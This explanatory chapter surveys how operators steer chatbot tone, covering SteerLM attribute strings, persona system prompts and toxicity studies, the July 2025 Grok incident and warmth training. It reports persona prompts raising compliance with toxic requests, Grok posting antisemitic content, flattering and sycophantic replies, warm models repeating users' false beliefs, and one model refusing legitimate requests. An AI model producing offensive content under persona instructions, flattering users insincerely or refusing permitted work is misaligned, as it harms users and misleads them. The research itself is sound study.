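Inoculation and pretraining tags shape a model before anyone uses it, but an assistant's operator can also set its tone during use, either with numerical values that the model learned in training or with an instruction in ordinary English. Both methods can make an assistant more or less offensive. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Personality Traits on LLM Bias and Toxicity*, gave three models prompts likely to draw out toxic text. An instruction to be agreeable cut the models' average toxicity scores by more than half, and an instruction to be disagreeable raised them by 41% to 150%.

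### Attribute values in SteerLM

BlenderBot's tone strings named one tone at a time. *SteerLM* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gave a 43-billion-parameter chatbot seven settings at once, each from 0 to 9: quality, helpfulness, creativity, humour, toxicity, violence and inappropriateness. The settings are added to the input as a string that might begin "quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9".

The scores come from Open Assistant, a public collection of 48,800 conversations in which people had rated the replies. Dong and colleagues converted the ratings to whole numbers and then trained in four steps.

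1. Train a scoring model that reads a conversation and writes the string of values for each reply.
2. Run the scoring model over the training data, including 348,600 further conversations that had no ratings.
3. Train the chatbot with the string placed before each reply.
4. Have the chatbot write new replies with quality set to 9, score what it actually wrote, and train it again on those replies with their real scores.

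They kept the bad conversations in the training data so that the chatbot could learn from both ends of each scale.

Training the chatbot on the scoring model's labels produced better answers than training it on the human ratings the scoring model had learned from. GPT-4 compared the chatbot's answers to 80 questions with those of ChatGPT-3.5. A version trained without attribute strings received 79.7% of ChatGPT's score, and a version whose strings held the human ratings received 96.2%. In a slightly improved version, replacing the human ratings with the scoring model's raised the score from 98.1% to 102.7%. Dong and colleagues attribute this to inconsistent raters, some of whom gave full marks more readily than others. The test measured overall answer quality, so it doesn't show that the toxicity labels in particular improved.

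### Changing the toxicity value

To test the toxicity setting, Dong and colleagues took 100 conversations from a collection in which people had tried to provoke an Anthropic model, choosing from those with the most inappropriate responses. They gave SteerLM only the opening messages and scored its replies with Perspective.

| Toxicity value at use | Average toxicity score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.063 |
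| 3 | 0.086 |
| 6 | 0.096 |
| 9 | 0.104 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, for comparison | 0.066 |

The average toxicity score rises with the setting, and more than half of the rise comes between 0 and 3. The range is narrow, however, and even at 9 the average is far below 0.5, the level at which Gehman and colleagues counted a text as toxic.

An average can hide a few very bad replies. If 95 replies scored 0.06 and five scored 0.90, the average would be about 0.10, close to SteerLM's at the highest setting. The table therefore doesn't show how many people would have received an offensive reply.

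The narrow range may come from an unusual combination of values. Dong and colleagues set quality and helpfulness to 9 in their other tests. If they did so here too, the model had to produce a reply that was excellent, helpful and extremely toxic at the top toxicity setting, and the training data can't have contained many of those. The model may have followed the quality and helpfulness values because they were more common in training.

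The test also didn't include SteerLM without a control string. ChatGPT-3.5 is a different model with different training, so comparing the two models' scores can't show whether setting toxicity to 0 made SteerLM less toxic.

The humour setting had a more abrupt effect. When asked for a joke, the chatbot told one at a setting of 9 but said it didn't know any at 6 or below. When asked for a good way to spend a day, it listed activities at low settings and answered "By spending it with you, of course!" at 9.

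Dong and colleagues see a use for high toxicity in making video game villains sound convincing, but warn that users could misuse the setting. They suggest letting users change only some of the attributes.

*HelpSteer2* (2024), a later paper on the method, points out that the original training does not explicitly make replies match the requested values. SteerLM 2.0 samples several replies to a prompt and trains the model towards

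p(reply | prompt, values) ∝ p(reply | prompt) × p(values | prompt, reply)

This is Bayes' rule again, with a scoring model providing the last factor, so training lowers the probability of replies that don't match the requested values.

Researchers still use attribute strings for comparison. *Steerable by Design* (2026) fine-tuned one copy of a 2.8-billion-parameter model on about 361,000 conversations with a SteerLM-style attribute list in each prompt, and a second copy with a written instruction for the same property.

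### Tone in ordinary English

Most assistants don't need the list of labels. Developers fine-tune them on a wide variety of instructions paired with responses that carry them out, so the model can follow an instruction about tone even if it has never seen that exact wording. The model learns what formal or spiteful writing looks like during pretraining, and learns to follow instructions during fine-tuning. The instruction replaces the label in p(reply | history, label) and is usually part of the system prompt.

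Setting the tone with an instruction saves the operator from labelling any data. But without scored examples, the operator has to test the model to find out what it will treat as "blunt" or "edgy". An instruction to be nasty also conflicts with most assistants' safety training, and the outcome depends on which has the stronger effect.

SteerLM's training format repeats the setting's values before every reply, while a system prompt normally appears once, at the start of a conversation that may become very long.

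### Ninety personas for ChatGPT

Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues ran the first large test of such instructions in *Toxicity in ChatGPT* (2023), using the version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI offered developers in March 2023. They used the system prompt to give the model one of 90 personas, or characters whose style it should imitate. Most were historical figures, and nine were plain descriptions such as "a good person".

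The model then did two tasks. In the first, it said something about a given subject, such as a country, a religion or a profession. Most of the reported results come from requests for something negative. In the second, it completed sentences from RealToxicityPrompts. The two tasks produced about 500,000 texts, which Perspective scored. For the first task, Deshpande and colleagues took the most toxic of five attempts, which makes the scores higher than those of typical replies. They also measured how often the model complied when openly asked for something toxic.

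| Persona | Toxicity, remarks on a subject | Complied with toxic requests | Toxicity, completed sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 13% | 0.09 |
| A good person | 0.06 | 17% | 0.09 |
| A normal person | 0.14 | 38% | 0.11 |
| A bad person | 0.62 | 96% | 0.42 |
| A nasty person | 0.63 | 92% | 0.53 |
| Businesspeople | 0.15 | 52% | 0.11 |
| Journalists | 0.29 | 70% | 0.15 |
| Dictators | 0.40 | 86% | 0.16 |

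The harmful personas had a much larger effect than the good one. "A good person" lowered the first score by 0.05 and left the score on the sentence task unchanged, whereas "a nasty person" raised the two scores by 0.52 and 0.44. This is partly because the model already scored near the bottom of the scale without a persona. Facebook AI's "hostile" and "calm" strings had earlier had a similarly uneven effect under provocation.

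Playing any character seems to have weakened the model's refusals. The model complied with toxic requests almost three times as often when playing "a normal person" as it did with no persona, and slightly more often when playing "a good person", though neither persona has an unpleasant trait. The persona results therefore mix a change of tone with a greater willingness to answer.

A persona based on a named figure, such as a dictator, brings opinions as well as a manner of speaking. Dictator personas scored 0.40 when the model had to give an opinion, but only 0.16 when it had to complete a sentence. The "nasty person" persona scored over 0.5 on both tasks.

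These figures are close to a worst case, because a model told to speak like a nasty person and say something bad about a country follows both instructions by insulting people. Deshpande and colleagues were concerned that a company could build such a persona into a product without users knowing about it.

### Personality instructions in later models

Wang and colleagues tested instructions closer to a tone setting. They wrote one instruction for the high end and one for the low end of each of the six personality traits in HEXACO, a psychological framework. The models first took a standard HEXACO questionnaire, and their answers shifted as intended. They then continued 1,199 prompts from the hardest part of RealToxicityPrompts. The table shows average Perspective scores multiplied by 100.

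| Instruction | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2 | 21.2 | 26.1 |
| High agreeableness | 6.4 | 9.1 | 10.6 |
| Low agreeableness | 33.0 | 31.8 | 36.7 |
| High extraversion | 9.5 | 11.2 | 14.1 |
| Low extraversion | 10.1 | 15.5 | 16.9 |
| High honesty-humility | 8.3 | 12.1 | 15.5 |
| Low honesty-humility | 11.9 | 11.5 | 18.1 |

High agreeableness gave the lowest score of the twelve instructions in every model. Unlike "a good person" in 2023, it made a clear difference on this kind of prompt, possibly because these models started from higher scores, which left more room to improve.

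Some of the drop in toxicity is probably unrelated to agreeableness. Toxicity fell in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and instruction, and it fell with both high and low extraversion. Perhaps any personality instruction leads the model to write in character instead of continuing in the style of a crude prompt. Wang and colleagues compared the personality instructions only with no instruction. Also testing an instruction unrelated to personality would have helped separate this effect from that of agreeableness.

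On 3,014 milder prompts from BOLD, the models already scored low without an instruction, between 2.6 and 3.5, and high agreeableness lowered the scores by less than one point. Low agreeableness raised them to 4.5 for GPT-4o-mini, 10.1 for Qwen and 15.3 for Llama. For an assistant that mostly handles ordinary requests, avoiding a disagreeable setting matters more than choosing an especially agreeable one.

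Setting Llama to low honesty-humility, the trait of insincere and self-important people, cut its toxicity by almost half. This was slightly more than high honesty-humility did, because the model produced flattery, a form of insincerity that a toxicity score can miss. In one prompt, a speaker swears about anyone who calls them out. GPT-4o-mini, set to low honesty-humility, continued that such a person is an "absolute genius". Wang and colleagues advise against using this setting to reduce toxicity, because a flattering model may also agree with users insincerely.

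### Four Chinese models

Safety training can limit the effect of a bad persona. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models*, adapted the 2023 persona test for Qwen-Turbo, DeepSeek-V3, Ernie 4.5 Turbo and Tencent's Hunyuan-Standard. They asked for remarks about 240 social groups, with wording that ranged from "say something good" to "say something toxic", and collected more than 1.4 million texts.

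For each group and wording, they calculated

r = toxicity with the persona ÷ toxicity without a persona

and then took the median. A value of 1 means that the persona made no difference.

In Qwen, the "hateful" persona reached a ratio of about 9.4 when the request was for something toxic. In DeepSeek, "nasty" exceeded 10 even with milder requests. Ratios for comparable personas in Hunyuan were typically between 1 and 1.3. The largest ratio, above 40, came from Ernie with a "dreadful" persona and a request to say something good. That ratio is less alarming than it looks because Ernie's toxicity without a persona was almost zero. A fortyfold rise from 0.01 to 0.40 would still end at a lower toxicity than a sixfold rise from 0.10 to 0.60.

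Hunyuan also refused most often, declining nearly half of the requests at the first attempt, compared with about 7% for DeepSeek. The toxicity scores cover only the replies that the models gave, so Hunyuan's low ratios mean that its answers stayed mild when it did answer. Liu and colleagues attribute this to its cautious safety mechanisms. However, Hunyuan also refused some requests that a user could have had good reasons to make.

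Checking the output helped here, as it had with BlenderBot. For the 1,000 cases in which Qwen had been most toxic, Liu and colleagues used a second model to review each draft and suggest changes. This substantially reduced the toxicity without retraining.

All three studies tested single replies, but the effect of a persona may fade in a longer conversation. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) reports that models with a persona at first complied with more harmful requests than the same models without one, and also refused more harmless ones. As the conversation continued, they refused more of the harmful requests and behaved more like the models without a persona. The extra compliance appeared in every category of harmful request except discrimination, the category closest to offensive language.

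### Grok in July 2025

In July 2025, instructions about tone caused Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, to post antisemitic and extremist content (Storyboard18, *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*). According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, a software update late on 7 July put outdated instructions back into the chatbot's input. They stayed there for 16 hours, until xAI disabled the chatbot.

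xAI said it had run experiments and ablations, which means taking out parts of the input to see what changes, and had traced the behaviour to three instructions. Willison (2025) reproduces the statement.

- Grok should speak plainly and be "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- It should work out the tone, context and language of the post it was answering and reflect them in its reply.
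- It should reply like a human, keep things engaging and not repeat what the post already contained.

According to xAI, these lines led Grok to set aside its core values to be engaging. They also made it reinforce views users had already expressed in a thread, including hate speech. The company singled out the second instruction, which it said made Grok prioritize matching earlier posts over answering responsibly or refusing.

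Grok had an instruction that let the user, rather than the operator, set the tone, which reverses the basic idea of a tone control string. Multi-Modal BlenderBot had already become more offensive after negative messages even with a string that set a pleasant tone, whereas Grok's instruction pushed it in the same direction as the hostile user.

The first instruction concerns content as much as tone, because it permits Grok to offend a particular group of people. The third looks harmless by itself. An operator reading the three instructions separately could easily have missed their combined effect in a thread full of abuse.

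xAI removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new system prompt. It blamed the faulty prompt, not the underlying model, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* reports. This may be only half of the explanation. The statement gives no offence rates with and without each line, and in the Chinese test the same kind of persona had very different effects on different models. A model with firmer refusals might have followed the same instructions and been merely rude. Musk himself said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which is a complaint about the model's behaviour as well as its instructions.

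### Tones that companies choose

Few operators want a rude assistant, and large developers aim for a friendly one. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) report in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* that OpenAI trains its models to be "empathetic" and "engaging", and that Anthropic wants a "warm relationship" with users. Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai go further, with chatbots designed for friendship or romance.

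Character.ai also lets users choose a tone by choosing a character. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) describes a large catalogue that includes "Toxic Girlfriend" and "Alice the Bully". A user who picks one of these in effect selects a negative tone string, knowing what it does.

That evaluation excluded the toxic characters because they would have inflated the results, so it can't show how much a user's choice of character changes the risk. Simulated users talked to an ordinary boyfriend character and an ordinary girlfriend character in 25 scenarios. Of 1,586 exchanges, 35.7% contained a harmful response, although the most common emotions in the replies were neutral (46.9%) and caring (15.1%). This suggests that a mild tone gives little assurance about the rest of a companion's behaviour. "Harmful" covers more than offensive language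 here, so the figure isn't a flag rate.

### The cost of warmth

A fixed tone label made BlenderBot seem less human. In newer assistants, a warm tone can also make answers less accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues took 3,667 message pairs from real chatbot conversations and rewrote each reply to be warmer while keeping its content. They then fine-tuned five models, ranging from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, on the rewritten data.

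To confirm that the models had become warmer, they used a measure based on GPT-2, which in simplified form is

warmth = log p(text | "The friend said") − log p(text | "The stranger said")

Text scores highly if it is more likely to come from a friend than from a stranger. All five models rose on this scale.

The warm models then answered trivia and medical questions, and questions testing whether they would repeat common falsehoods or conspiracy theories. The original models were wrong 4% to 35% of the time, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.2 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points. The paper's abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, which overstates the typical result.

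The gap in error rates between the warm models and the originals widened to 11.9 percentage points when the user's message expressed sadness, and to 11 points when it included a wrong answer that the user believed.

Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. The warm models did about as well as before on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, with one exception in the smallest model. Their replies were shorter, but controlling for length reduced the effect only to 7.0 points. The researchers also fine-tuned two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). Error rates for these models ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than before, so fine-tuning alone did not explain the effect.

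Asking for warmth in the system prompt had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect. The largest increases in errors, 14 points in Qwen and 12 in Llama, occurred when the user had stated a false belief. An operator who only writes "be warm and empathetic" may therefore see some of the same increase in errors.

The warmer models refused harmful requests about as often as before. Ibrahim and colleagues did not measure offensive language, so it is unknown whether the loss of accuracy came with fewer offensive replies. A developer who wants fewer insults may not need warmth, however. In Facebook AI's Reddit test, the neutral tone "casual" reduced flagged replies almost as much as "calm". If a plain, neutral style has the same effect in a modern assistant, it could prevent much of the offence without the errors that came with warmth.
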